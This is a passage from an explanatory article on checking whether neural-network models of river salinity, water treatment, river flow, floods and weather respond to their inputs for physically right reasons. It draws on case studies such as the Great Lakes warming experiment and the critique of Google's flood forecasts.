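| 66 | 13 | 32.7 | 66.7 | 72.4 |
| 26 | 5 | 35.4 | 67.1 | 71.1 |
| 16 | 3 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 71.3 |

Before refitting, the held-out errors differed by little more than 1%. Going by those errors alone, a modeller would have chosen the 66-weight network.

All three networks then failed the replicative check because their errors were strongly correlated from one day to the next. This can mean that an input is missing, but some correlation was unavoidable because 14-day forecasts made on successive days share 13 days of unknown weather. Choosing new inputs was outside the scope of the study, so the researchers instead retrained the networks with an error model in which each day's error depended on the errors of the previous two days plus a new random part. This removed most of the correlation but slightly raised the held-out errors.

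The structural check came next. Salinity at Murray Bridge should rise with the salinity upstream and fall with the flow. The researchers also expected Waikerie to matter most, then Mannum, then flow. These are the percentages in their 2016 draft for the refitted networks, in the order Waikerie / Mannum / flow:

| Method | 66 weights | 26 weights | 16 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's | 34.3 / 19.2 / 46.5 | 45.4 / 28.3 / 26.3 | 31.4 / 15.8 / 52.8 |
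| Connection weights | 36.8 / 0.2 / −63.0 | 51.9 / 41.5 / −6.6 | 25.7 / 71.3 / 3.0 |
| Modified connection weights | 49.0 / −5.6 / −45.4 | 44.8 / 36.4 / −18.8 | 20.5 / 38.2 / −41.3 |
| Profile | 42.2 / 24.8 / 33.0 | 49.4 / 33.0 / 17.7 | 45.6 / 32.1 / 22.4 |
| Partial derivatives | 26.7 / 33.8 / 39.5 | 26.2 / 37.6 / 36.2 | 24.6 / 38.3 / 37.1 |

Only the 26-weight network has all the expected signs under both signed methods. Each of the other two has one wrong sign, on a small value: −5.6 for Mannum in the largest network, under modified connection weights, and +3.0 for flow in the smallest, under connection weights. A modeller who used only one of the methods would therefore have accepted one of these two networks as well.

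These numbers don't support the draft's claim that the 26-weight network has the expected order under all the methods. The partial derivatives put Mannum first, flow second and Waikerie last, and they also put Waikerie last in the other two networks. Even two versions of this method give different rankings, since the draft reports the expected order in its plot of relative sensitivities, which rescale each slope by the size of the input and output.

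The expected ranking is also weak prior knowledge, because it came from an earlier statistical analysis that picked the three inputs from 1,304 candidates in the same river records. A network could therefore depart from this ranking without contradicting anything known about rivers.

Comparing the networks with known travel times gives the best evidence in the salinity case, because travel times come from knowledge of the river and predict when each input should matter. Water takes about 14 days to get from Waikerie to Murray Bridge when the flow is 17,000 to 21,000 megalitres a day. From Mannum, it takes that long only when the flow is much lower, around 6,500. For a forecast 14 days ahead, Waikerie should therefore matter most at moderately high flows and Mannum at low ones. The slopes of the 26-weight network roughly follow this pattern. Mannum has almost no effect when the river is fresh,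 which is usually when the flow is high, and more effect when it is salty. The 66-weight network has many more slopes with the wrong sign, and flow is its dominant input at low to medium flows.

After refitting, the 26-weight network also had the lowest held-out error, so it was best by both the structural check and the usual test. This makes the case less striking than it first appears. *Beyond validation*, a conference paper by Humphrey, Maier and colleagues (2021), describes the case without mentioning the refit. It reports the errors from before the refit, by which the largest network looks best, and ranks the networks by Garson's method and modified connection weights alone.

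### Alum and cloudy water

In the water treatment case, scores and behaviour conflict more sharply. The data are 202 measurements from jar tests, in which a technician adds different doses of alum to jars of the same water and measures the results. The researchers trained on 162 measurements and held out 40. They measured turbidity in NTU, the standard unit.

| Weights | Hidden nodes | Held-out error (NTU) | Average relative error |
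|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 14 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 85 | 12 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.32 | 72% |

The 99-weight network is best by the usual measure, shown in the third column, but the gap is small for a test with 40 measurements, where chance alone can easily change an error by 10%. The same network is clearly the worst by relative error, which gives more weight to mistakes on clear water. It tended to underestimate the turbidity of clear water, and some of its predictions were below zero, which is impossible for turbidity.

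Importance percentages were of little use here. Raw-water turbidity alone accounts for about 19% of the variation in treated-water turbidity and alum dose alone for about 7%, but together they account for about 76%, presumably because the effect of a dose depends on how cloudy the raw water is. The researchers therefore used the Profile method and examined the shapes of the curves. They expected cloudier raw water to give cloudier treated water, and more alum to give clearer water. They also expected higher ultraviolet absorbance to make the treated water cloudier, because the dissolved organic matter that absorbs ultraviolet light also uses up alum. Colour and pH should have little effect, and predictions should stay between about 0 and 6 NTU.

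The 99-weight network got the two main responses backwards, predicting that turbidity would fall as the raw water got cloudier and rise with more alum. An operator who used it to choose a dose might add less alum to clear the water. The 85-weight network's curves for pH and ultraviolet absorbance changed direction, and it too predicted negative turbidity. The 8-weight network behaved as expected, and its predicted turbidity dropped sharply once the dose passed a threshold, as it had in earlier experiments.

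Part of that success was guaranteed because the network had only one hidden node. The partial derivative then has a single term, w·(1 − h²)·v, whose sign never changes, so each curve must rise throughout or fall throughout, whatever the data. The network could still have got the directions wrong, so the signs for raw turbidity, alum and ultraviolet absorbance were a test. A network with random signs would get all three right one time in eight.

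The jar tests also allowed a stricter check, which the researchers did not report. The 202 measurements came from only 29 samples of raw water, with about seven alum doses tested on each. Because technicians set the doses themselves, the measurements show the effect of alum experimentally. A tester could vary the dose in the network for one sample and compare the predicted curve with the jar results, without relying on a general expectation about alum.

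The small number of samples may also explain how a network with 99 weights and 162 training examples did so well on held-out data. Many held-out measurements were probably of water that was also in the training data, at a slightly different dose. A network could do well on them without responding sensibly to water from a new source.

The plausible network was not clearly the best, because it fitted the training data visibly worse than the others and the researchers thought it might be too simple. They suggested that a network with about two hidden nodes, trained more carefully, might pass all three kinds of validation. Five of their 75 networks had two hidden nodes, but they did not report how those responded.

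They also acknowledged that they had paid little attention to training. They did not use early stopping, which ends training when the error on a separate set of data starts to rise, so ordinary good practice might have prevented some of the strange behaviour. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra weights, strongly favoured the 8-weight network on the held-out data but favoured the 85-weight one on the training data.

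### Inputs that move together

The Profile method suits the treatment data better than the river data. In the River Murray, the salinities at Waikerie and Mannum have a correlation of 0.86, and both tend to be low when the flow is high. The method ignores these relationships. When it holds the other inputs at their minimum, it combines very fresh water at Waikerie with a very low flow, and then raises the salinity at Mannum to its maximum. These conditions are unlikely ever to occur together, so a strange forecast there is weak evidence about the network. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues therefore judged the method unsuitable for the river's sensitivity curves, though they still listed its percentages. The treatment data also have this problem to some extent, since colour and ultraviolet absorbance have a correlation of 0.76.

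Partial derivatives avoid these infeasible combinations because each slope is calculated at a point that occurred in the data. Mount, Dawson and Abrahart (2013), in *Legitimising data-driven models*, had used them in this way to examine networks that forecast the flow of the River Ouse at Skelton, in Yorkshire. They calculated the relative sensitivity

Rs = (∂O/∂x_i) · (x_i / O)

for every day in about 30 years of records. It is roughly the percentage change in the forecast when an input rises by 1%. They then plotted these values against the forecasts, to see whether an input's effect changed smoothly from low flows to high ones.

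In one of their tests, they trained networks with two, three, four and five hidden nodes, using the previous day's flows in three tributaries (the Swale, the Nidd and the Ure) as inputs. On data not used to fit the weights (though used to decide when to stop training), the errors were 21.94, 21.63, 21.62 and 21.58 m³/s, so the largest network was best by a small margin. But in the networks with four and five nodes, the sensitivities were widely scattered at moderate and high flows, so two days with similar forecasts could have quite different sensitivities, which suggests overfitting. The network with three nodes sometimes forecast less water at Skelton when the Nidd carried more. Mount and colleagues preferred the network with two nodes because of its response to the inputs, which they called the most "mechanistically legitimate".

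Even that network nearly ignored the Swale, which typically supplied about 40% of the flow at Skelton, compared with 18% from the Nidd. Their simple linear regression had a similar fault, visible in its coefficients. It predicts an extra 1.56 m³/s at Skelton for each extra 1 m³/s in the Nidd, which is more water than arrived, but only 0.42 m³/s for each extra 1 m³/s in the Swale. The Nidd's flow probably indicates rain over the whole area, including ungauged streams. This can work well for forecasting, but the regression would give the wrong answer if someone released extra water into the Nidd on a dry day.

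Partial derivatives do not fully solve the problem of correlated inputs, because a slope at a real data point still describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed. In the example of the two rain gauges, Model B has a slope of −2 for the second gauge even at a typical data point such as (5, 5). A wrong sign like this may not affect any forecast until the inputs stop moving together.

A tester could instead change correlated inputs together, as they change in nature. Raising both rain gauge readings by 1 is realistic, but it raises the output of both model A and model B by 1, so the test no longer detects the fault. The more closely a test follows the pattern of the data, the less it adds to the test on held-out data. The right test depends on whether users expect the inputs to stop changing together in practice.

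Importance percentages can be unreliable for reasons other than correlated inputs. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of these methods and found that no method was consistently accurate. The results depend heavily on the size of the network and on the weights that training happens to find. Slopes and curves are easier to interpret, because a tester can compare them directly with a statement such as "more alum gives clearer water".

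### Good answers for the right reasons

In their 2023 overview of neural networks in environmental modelling, Maier, Galelli and colleagues call it a myth that a network can be used with confidence if it does well on held-out data. They say it must also do well "for the right reasons", which is close to the system dynamics principle. However, the checks they recommend again test only the network's response.

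They apply the sign test for rain to the weights, arguing, for example, that nobody should deploy a model whose overall connection weight between rainfall and river flow is negative. When a network fails such a check, they suggest removing redundant inputs, using fewer hidden nodes, or looking for a better set of weights. A modeller can also enforce the expected signs during training by allowing only positive overall weights for rainfall and only negative ones for evaporation.

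They claim that these checks at least ensure that a relationship is not incorrect, but this is too strong for connection weights. The two-input network above would satisfy such a constraint because its overall weight for upstream salinity is positive, yet its forecast falls as upstream salinity rises over most of that input's range. To guarantee the direction of the relationship, a modeller has to constrain the slopes themselves. One sufficient condition is that every path from an input to the output has the same sign, because the tanh curve never slopes downwards.

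The practical benefit of the checks is also less certain than some of these papers suggest. Humphrey and colleagues (2021) conclude that relying on held-out error can produce models that perform poorly in operation, and that their two cases demonstrate this. The cases show networks with similar errors and very different responses, but they don't include a trial in which the implausible networks were used and performed worse. The danger is easy to see at a treatment plant, because the operator changes the alum dose. For the river forecasts, it would depend on the inputs changing in new ways.

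There is little evidence on how often modellers now check structural validity. Humphrey and colleagues wrote in 2021 that developers of neural networks generally did not consider it, citing a 2014 review. Two years later, Maier, Galelli and colleagues still described a field that concentrated on network designs and training methods at the expense of other steps, including validation, but neither paper gives a count.

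A lack of software is only part of the explanation. Humphrey released a free R package, validann, that runs all five methods and the other two kinds of validation. According to its manual, Humphrey (2017), *Validation Tools for Artificial Neural Networks*, the package trains only networks with a single hidden layer and calculates partial derivatives only for networks trained with its own function. Version 1.2.1 dates from April 2017. Hydrologists who predict river flow using networks with more hidden layers would need other tools, and would still have to decide which responses to expect.

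## River-flow models under warming

A river-flow model estimates how much water passes a point on a river each day from the rain, temperature and other weather over the catchment (the land that drains to that point). Hydrologists have long used process-based models, whose equations describe how water moves between stores such as snow, soil and groundwater. Many now use long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are neural networks for sequences. These are far larger than the networks for salinity and water treatment. Some hydrologists also want to use LSTMs to estimate how much water rivers will carry in a warmer climate, for which nobody has test data.

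### Why LSTMs predict river flow well

Snow that falls in January may not reach the river until April, so a river-flow model needs a memory. An LSTM typically reads the past 365 days of weather one day at a time, and carries a list of numbers, its memory cells, from each day to the next:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))

Here c is the content of a cell and g is new information from that day's weather. The network recalculates the gates f, i and o every day as fractions between 0 and 1. Gate f sets how much old content to keep, i how much new information to add, and o how much to pass on. A cell whose f stays near 1 can keep its content for months, much as a snowpack keeps water. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the h values plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.

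The LSTM's other advantage is that it can learn from more data. Modellers usually fit a process-based model to one catchment at a time, but they can train a single LSTM on hundreds, along with data on each one's soil, slope and land cover. It can then predict flow on rivers outside its training data. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested this at 71 sites in the Great Lakes basin. They scored the models by Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect model. The LSTM's median was above 0.71, while three process-based models with settings taken from nearby rivers had medians of 0.54 to 0.58. Process-based models fitted to the sites' own records did slightly better than the LSTM.

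In 2022, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues stated in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* that deep learning gave the most accurate predictions of flow from rainfall. Two studies from 2026 put that lead in doubt. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* presents a process-based model that matches deep learning's accuracy on three continents. In the other study, which Owen reports in *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*, a system run by human forecasters generally beat machine learning models, especially at longer lead times.

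### No held-out data for a warmer climate

Modellers cannot yet test a model's predictions for 2080 against measured flows. The nearest substitute is a differential split-sample test, in which they fit the model to years with one kind of climate and test it on years with another, such as cool years and then warm ones. Behfar, Booij and Nourani tested both conceptual and AI models this way in *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change*. But warm years on record are rarely several degrees warmer than cool ones. They may also be sunnier, so a model that wrongly treats the effect of sunshine as an effect of temperature could still pass.

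To test whether river-flow models respond plausibly to warming, Wi and Steinschneider (2022) raised the input temperatures by up to 4 °C and left rainfall unchanged. In catchments without glaciers, they expected more evaporation and so less water in the river. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often predicted more water over the year instead. One trained on 531 catchments across the United States made this mistake less often.

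That test covered only the sign of the models' response. Their 2024 experiment also tested its size, using two methods of estimating an input called potential evapotranspiration (PET). PET is how much water would evaporate from the land and its plants if they never ran short of it.

### Two estimates of evaporation

The Hamon method estimates PET from temperature and the length of the day:

PET = k · H · e(T) / (T + 273.2)

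H is the number of daylight hours, T the temperature in °C, k a constant, and e(T) the vapour pressure of saturated air, which rises steeply with temperature. The Priestley–Taylor method starts from energy:

PET = k′ · R · s(T) / (s(T) + γ)

R is net radiation, the energy the ground gains from sunlight and other radiation minus what it loses. s(T) is the slope of the vapour pressure curve, γ is roughly constant, and k′ can also be treated as constant.

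Warming raises the Hamon estimate of PET much more than it raises the estimate from the other formula. If a 15 °C day becomes a 19 °C day, e(T) rises from 1.71 to 2.20 kilopascals and the Hamon estimate rises by 27%. In the other formula, the fraction s/(s + γ) rises only from about 0.62 to 0.67, so PET rises by about 8% if R stays the same. Warming also raises R, but generally by less than 5% in the Great Lakes catchments.

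Hydrologists consider the smaller increase more realistic because evaporation takes energy, and warmer air does not bring much more sunshine. Both methods still work well on historical data because warm seasons are also sunny, so the difference between them appears only when temperature rises and sunshine does not. Wi and Steinschneider scaled the two estimates to have very similar long-term averages, and models trained with either one performed about equally well.

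### The Great Lakes experiment

The data cover 212 catchments that drain into the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River. Wi and Steinschneider trained their networks on 141 of them, using records from 2000 to 2010, and kept the other 71 catchments and the years 2011 to 2017 for testing. They trained every model separately with each PET estimate and repeated each training ten times from different starting points. Then they added 4 °C to every daily minimum and maximum temperature, recalculated PET, and left rain, sunshine, humidity and wind unchanged.

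The three process-based models (HBV, SAC-SMA and HYMOD) predicted median declines in mean flow across catchments of 17% to 25% with the Hamon estimate of potential evapotranspiration (PET), but only 6% to 9% with the Priestley–Taylor estimate. The LSTM predicted about the same decline as the process-based models with Hamon PET, and still predicted a decline of about 20% with Priestley–Taylor PET.

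If the LSTM had learned from its PET input that PET governs how much water evaporates, its predicted water loss should have been much smaller when PET rose less. The predicted loss hardly changed, so it must have come mainly from the temperature inputs, which rose by 4 °C in both cases. Temperature is a shortcut here. It predicts evaporation well in the historical data, where its correlation with Priestley–Taylor PET averages 0.83, but much of that correlation comes from the sunshine that accompanies warm weather. As with the two rain gauges in the first section, the data could not determine how much weight each input should get.

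A sign test would have missed this, because the LSTM correctly predicted less water. The tester needed to know roughly how much less.

More varied training data might help, because an LSTM trained on catchments in Georgia could learn from them how Michigan's would behave in a warmer climate. Wi and Steinschneider tried this with the network trained on 531 US catchments, which takes temperature, radiation and vapour pressure as inputs, but not PET. For 29 catchments in the Great Lakes basin, its median predicted loss of flow was about 25%, even larger than the regional LSTM's.

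To find out why, they compared pairs of US catchments with almost the same rainfall. Rivers in catchments that were 4 °C warmer than their pair carried about 20% less water on average, close to what the network predicted for 4 °C of warming. But the warmer catchments also got about 9% more sunshine, and their potential evapotranspiration (PET) was about 20% higher. With sunshine held constant, 4 °C of warming would raise PET by only 9% to 14%. The network seems to have learned the difference between cool places and warm, sunny ones, and applied it to a place that gets warmer without getting sunnier. Adding more catchments would not fix this if warm places are usually sunny too.

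The wider training data helped in other ways. When the researchers updated the fixed facts about each catchment, such as its average temperature, to match the warmer climate, the regional LSTM and its constrained variants predicted implausible *gains* in water at 15% to 40% of sites. The national network's predictions stayed stable. Its seasonal timing was also closer to that of the process-based models, which shift more flow to winter and early spring as snow turns to rain.

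### Building the water balance into the network

Hoedt and colleagues introduced the mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) in 2021. Unlike a standard LSTM, it cannot predict more water than has fallen. Its cells store amounts of water. Each day it adds the rain to the cells, moves water between them, releases a fraction from each and keeps the rest. One cell, called the trash cell, collects water that leaves the catchment without reaching the river. The predicted flow is the water released from all the other cells.

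Conserving mass was not enough to correct the MC-LSTM's response to warming, because conservation prevents a model from creating water but doesn't limit how much it can remove on warm days. The MC-LSTM was also fairly insensitive to the choice of PET estimate.

Wi and Steinschneider therefore added a second rule, that the water lost on any day cannot exceed PET:

flow = water released from the other cells + max(0, trash − PET)

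If the network sends 5 mm to the trash cell on a day when PET is 3 mm, the model returns the extra 2 mm to the river. This version, the MC-LSTM-PET, lost considerably less water with Priestley–Taylor PET than with Hamon PET and closely followed the process-based models in both cases. It also predicted historical flows about as well as the other networks, though the standard LSTM was best on some measures.

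The MC-LSTM-PET's response improved partly by design, since a lower PET automatically lowers the limit on losses. The researchers also checked the mechanism by comparing the water in the trash cell with evaporation estimates from GLEAM, a dataset derived from satellite observations that none of the models had trained on. The median Kling–Gupta score was 0.53 to 0.57 for the MC-LSTM, while the MC-LSTM-PET did about as well as the two best process-based models, which scored 0.79 to 0.80. But GLEAM uses the Priestley–Taylor method, so the comparison favours any model whose losses follow Priestley–Taylor PET.

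### Impulse responses

Adding 4 °C to each day's temperature for eleven years gives one number per catchment. An impulse response is more detailed because it describes how flow changes on each day after a brief change in one input.

The direct way to get a model's impulse response is to run the model twice, once with the recorded weather and once with a single day altered, and subtract the first run's flow from the second's. Suppose an extra 10 mm of rain on Monday raises the flow by 1 mm on Monday, 3 mm on Tuesday, 2 mm on Wednesday and 1 mm on Thursday (flow in millimetres is the volume of river water divided by the catchment's area). Dividing by the 10 mm of extra rain gives the impulse response: 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. These add up to 0.7, so 70% of the extra rain reaches the river. A tester can check the signs, the delay and the total, which must not exceed 1.

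*Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026) reports impulse responses for rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET) from an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. The method lets the response vary over time and with the size of the impulse. In over 70% of rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature went with higher simulated flow and faster movement of water through the catchment, even without rain. In snow-dominated catchments, the LSTM often used PET as a stand-in for snowmelt.

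Warming raises a river's flow when it melts snow. In a catchment fed by rain, a warm dry spell should dry out the soil and, if anything, lower the flow. The researchers suggest several possible reasons why a model might predict a rise there instead, including seasonal patterns, training on snowy and rainy catchments together, missing inputs, and networks' tendency to learn simple shortcuts. For instance, a network might apply a rule about snowmelt to places that get little snow. Some rain-dominated catchments do get snow, so predicting a small rise in flow there is not always wrong.

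This fault is the opposite of the one in the Great Lakes experiment, where warming lowered flow too much. Both findings can be true, because a network can respond differently to a warm week and a warm decade. But a modeller cannot correct both faults just by making the network less sensitive to temperature.

Bayati and colleagues say they evaluate the model's "internal functioning". Impulse responses, however, are evidence about the response and not the mechanism.

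*HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physics tests for hydrological models, includes a case study of an LSTM for flood forecasting. The network passed several tests, such as keeping runoff within plausible bounds and predicting more runoff in a wetter catchment. But it failed every test with inputs outside its training conditions. When the testers added 120 mm of rain, its predicted runoff was at one point 0.18 mm a day lower than without the extra rain. It also narrowly failed the warming test because it responded too weakly. Its runoff fell by 0.088 units for each unit of added evaporative demand, and the test required at least 0.10, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed the result.

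### Comparing the model with the real river

All these tests compare the model with an expectation. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes comparing it with the river instead. Nobody can rerun a real river with one day altered, but an analyst can estimate its impulse response statistically from past records. In the simplest version, each day's flow is a weighted sum of recent rainfall:

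Q(t) = b0·P(t) + b1·P(t−1) + b2·P(t−2) + … + error

With the weights from the earlier example, 10 mm of rain yesterday and 20 mm today contribute 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 mm to today's flow. Years of records provide thousands of such equations, from which the analyst can estimate the weights. Kirchner's method also allows the weights to vary with rain intensity and ground wetness. The analyst applies the method separately to the measured flows and the model's simulated flows, then compares the two sets of weights.

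Hydrologists have long used a similar curve, the unit hydrograph, to describe how a river responds to a unit of rain. Kirchner and colleagues first proposed this kind of comparison in 1996. It applies in the same way to process-based models and neural networks, and it can reveal when a model gets the total flow right but releases storm water too slowly.

The method should work better for rain than for temperature. If warm days in the records are also sunny, a statistical estimate from the real river will mix the effects of warmth and sunshine, as the LSTM did. The curves could then match because both share this error.

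### Are the yardsticks any better?

Process-based models are also simplifications, and their predictions often differ. In the Great Lakes experiment with Priestley–Taylor PET, two of the three process-based models mostly predicted that warming would raise the lowest flows, while the third predicted a fall. *Functional relationships reveal differences in the water cycle representation* (2023) found that global water models differ strongly in how quantities such as groundwater recharge vary with rainfall and radiation. Beven (2026), in a commentary on deep learning, calls hydrology "an inexact science". A modeller could reasonably ask why an LSTM's predictions should have to match those of any of these models.

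Wi and Steinschneider's main comparison assumes only that a river should lose less water when potential evapotranspiration (PET) rises less. The three process-based models agree on this despite their other differences, but their agreement isn't independent evidence because each model uses PET to limit evaporation. The physics of evaporation supports the assumption better, as do earlier studies which found that temperature-based methods exaggerate drying. There is no comparable prior knowledge for the lowest flows, so the experiment can't determine which model is right about them.

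The scenario may also be an unfair test of a neural network. Raising only the temperature breaks correlations that held throughout training, and Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that this may make the results unreliable. Still, anyone who uses an LSTM for climate projections will give it roughly this kind of input, because climate models project large rises in temperature and much smaller or less certain changes in sunshine. Real warming would also change humidity and heavy rain, so the researchers recommend further tests with climate model output, in which all the inputs change together.

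Enforcing the water balance can make a model less accurate when the data are wrong. Rain gauges often catch too little, particularly when it snows. Suppose a mountain catchment receives 1,100 mm of precipitation a year, of which 250 mm evaporates and 850 mm reaches the river, but the gauges record only 800 mm. A standard LSTM can learn to predict 850 mm. A mass-conserving one cannot average more than 800 mm over the long run, so it will be less accurate even though its structure is more faithful to physics. According to Wi and Steinschneider, such constraints have reduced accuracy in some studies and improved it in others. Their PET limit assumes that water leaves only by evaporation or down the river, which suits the Great Lakes better than a dry region where farmers pump water out.

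The internal workings of LSTMs also provide an argument in their favour. Wi and Steinschneider report that Lees and colleagues (2022) found memory cells in LSTMs trained only to predict flow, and that these cells correlate strongly with independent measures of soil moisture and snow. This is good evidence that the networks track stored water, but it is little evidence of how they remove that water when the air warms. A network could track soil moisture very accurately and still dry the soil according to temperature instead of energy.

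### A ceiling on extreme flows

Climate change also brings floods larger than any in the training data, and an LSTM may be unable to predict them. Each h value lies between −1 and 1, because it is a tanh multiplied by the gate o, which lies between 0 and 1. The predicted flow is a constant plus a weighted sum of the h values, so it cannot exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, however much rain falls.

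In practice, predictions may level off well before that limit. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste and colleagues, 2025) showed that saturated gates can cap predictions below the highest flow in the training data. Konold and Schulz (2026) cite this finding in the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. In a metamorphic test, the predicted flow would stay the same as rainfall kept increasing. A held-out test with only ordinary floods would not reveal this cap.

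### Google's flood forecasts

The best-known LSTM for river flow is Google's. The company's early-warning platform publishes flood forecasts for more than 80 countries. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google Research reported that the model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges up to five days ahead. They found these forecasts at least as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, a global system that uses a process-based model.

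In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) re-examined that evidence and questioned three choices Google had made in scoring the forecasts on past data. Holger Maier, who worked on the salinity and water treatment networks, is a co-author. They did not test how the LSTM responds to its inputs, and they state that they are not criticising LSTMs as such.

1. *Thresholds.* Google defined a flood separately for the real river and for the model. A 10-year flood is a flow that a river exceeds once in ten years on average. If the model always predicts 80% of the true flow, its own threshold will be 800 m³/s where the river's is 1,000. When the river reaches 1,050 and the model predicts 840, Google counts a hit. Li and colleagues count a miss, because 840 is below the river's threshold.
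2. *Timing.* Google counted a hit if the model and the river crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. Li and colleagues required the same day.
3. *Size.* Google reported results for floods with return periods of up to 10 years. Li and colleagues added 50-year and 100-year floods.

They pooled the results from all 5,065 gauged river basins in Google's data and looked only at same-day estimates, with no lead time:

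| Return period | Floods missed, Google's criteria | Floods missed, stricter criteria | False alarms, Google's criteria | False alarms, stricter criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 95% | 79% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 94% | 83% | 99% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of predicted floods that did not happen. The paper's abstract highlights error rates above 90%, which appear only when both of the stricter criteria are applied.

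Google's thresholds are easier to defend than its timing. If a model always predicts 80% of the true flow, a service that knows this can still warn people on the right day by using the model's own threshold. *AIFL* (2026), which describes another global LSTM, defends this choice as consistent with the model's outputs and useful where river records are poor. Li and colleagues accept it in some contexts but point out that it hides errors in the size of a flood, which matters when officials decide whom to evacuate. This choice can also penalise a good model, because a perfect prediction counts as an error if it falls between two slightly different thresholds.

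A two-day tolerance is hard to justify for a same-day estimate on a fast river, where the flood may be over within two days. Requiring the same day is strict, since a flood that peaks around midnight can count as both a miss and a false alarm. For 5-year floods, changing only the timing rule lowers the median F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model, from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

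The F1 scores for the rarest floods also need careful interpretation. *Hapi* (2026), which presents another flood model, explains that F1 depends on how common the event is and so cannot be used to compare skill between return periods. Suppose a model catches half of all floods and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. If floods occur on one day in 1,000, about a third of its alarms are correct. If they occur on one day in 10,000, only about 5% are, although the model is no worse at telling floods from quiet days. Rare floods do seem harder to predict, since *Hapi*'s skill fell with rarity even on a measure that accounts for this effect, but the fall in F1 exaggerates the difference.

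By Google's own criteria, the model still missed about two thirds of 10-year floods, even with no lead time. It did better than GloFAS under both kinds of threshold, but Li and colleagues argue that a local agency should compare it with the regional model the agency already uses.

Google does not appear to have published a reply, but its researchers commented privately on a draft, and Li and colleagues thank them for improving the paper's balance. Razavi, Li and colleagues (2025) were harsher in an earlier conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models*, where they wrote that the 2024 paper had "multiple critical flaws" that inflated the model's skill.

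In April 2026 Cohen, Amira and colleagues at Google described version 2 of the system without citing the critique. They report that for rivers with gauges in the training data, its forecasts six days ahead are about as accurate as the old version's same-day estimates. For rivers without gauges, the gain is one day. They measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is based on squared errors over all days, most of which have no flood. The paper gives no scores for flood events. Both referees raised this in the public review, and Konold and Schulz asked for them, noting that the 2024 paper had included such scores. They also pointed out that adding forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, made the predicted flows vary less, which could mean that the model underestimates flood peaks.

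Neither Google's paper nor the critique tests how changing the rain or temperature inputs affects the model's predictions. Google has released code for training both versions, so outside researchers could now run the 4 °C experiment on them.

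## Weather models given textbook experiments

Meteorologists know much about how the atmosphere responds to a disturbance, and in 2023 two researchers used that knowledge to test Pangu-Weather, a neural network built at Huawei. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It takes in the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure of the whole atmosphere and outputs their values some hours later, and users feed the output back in for longer forecasts. Pangu-Weather slightly outperformed the leading physics-based model, the IFS of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on standard measures of accuracy, although its developers did not write any laws of physics into it.

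Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classical experiments on a neural-network weather model in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. Each time, they started from an average atmosphere, added a local disturbance and watched it develop. The training data contained no such starting state, because an average of many winters is smoother than any single day.

The average atmosphere does not stay still by itself, so they subtracted its drift at every step:

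x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N the network, x̄ the average state and f any extra push, such as heating. The bracketed term is the change the network predicts starting from the average state. Without a disturbance, x stays at x̄, so any change must come from the disturbance.

Hakim and Masanam expected the network to fail because nothing in its training prevented a change over Indonesia from immediately altering the weather in Canada. In the real atmosphere, winds and waves take time to carry a signal around the globe.

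### Heating the tropics

The first experiment warmed the air in a band along the equator, centred on the longitude of Indonesia, by 0.1 °C a day for 20 days. Matsuno in 1966 and Gill in 1980 had worked out the response to this kind of heating from simplified equations for a fluid on a rotating planet.

Heated air rises and draws in air near the ground. The Earth's rotation does not deflect this inflow at the equator, so it runs straight along it. Further north and south, the rotation bends the inflow into two low-pressure swirls, one in each hemisphere. Slow-moving waves carry the swirls westwards, so the swirls should lie at the western end of the heating. Higher up, the disturbance should send waves towards the poles as a chain of alternating highs and lows. These waves should be stronger in the winter hemisphere, where the jet stream guides them better.

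Pangu-Weather produced all of this. After five days only a slight change had appeared near the heating. By day 20 the chain had spread across both hemispheres, with larger highs and lows in the northern winter. The height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals (hPa), normally about 5.5 km, had changed by more than 100 metres in places. The two swirls were at the western end of the heating, as the theory predicts.

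### Starting a hurricane

The hurricane experiment started with a weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic, at 15°N 40°W, added to the average atmosphere of July to September. Other runs used stronger and weaker lows. Lows that began less than about 5 hPa below normal pressure did not intensify, while deeper ones quickly grew into hurricanes. The storms moved north-west around the region of high pressure over the subtropical Atlantic, and the stronger ones turned further north, as real storms tend to.

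Then they took a strong disturbance that had grown rapidly and set the initial humidity to zero. The storm died away.

Theory predicts this because a hurricane gets its energy from water vapour. Vapour from the warm sea condenses in rising air and releases heat, which lowers the pressure and draws in more moist air. Without vapour, there is no heat to keep the storm going against friction. The experiment is an extreme-condition test of the kind system dynamics modellers use.

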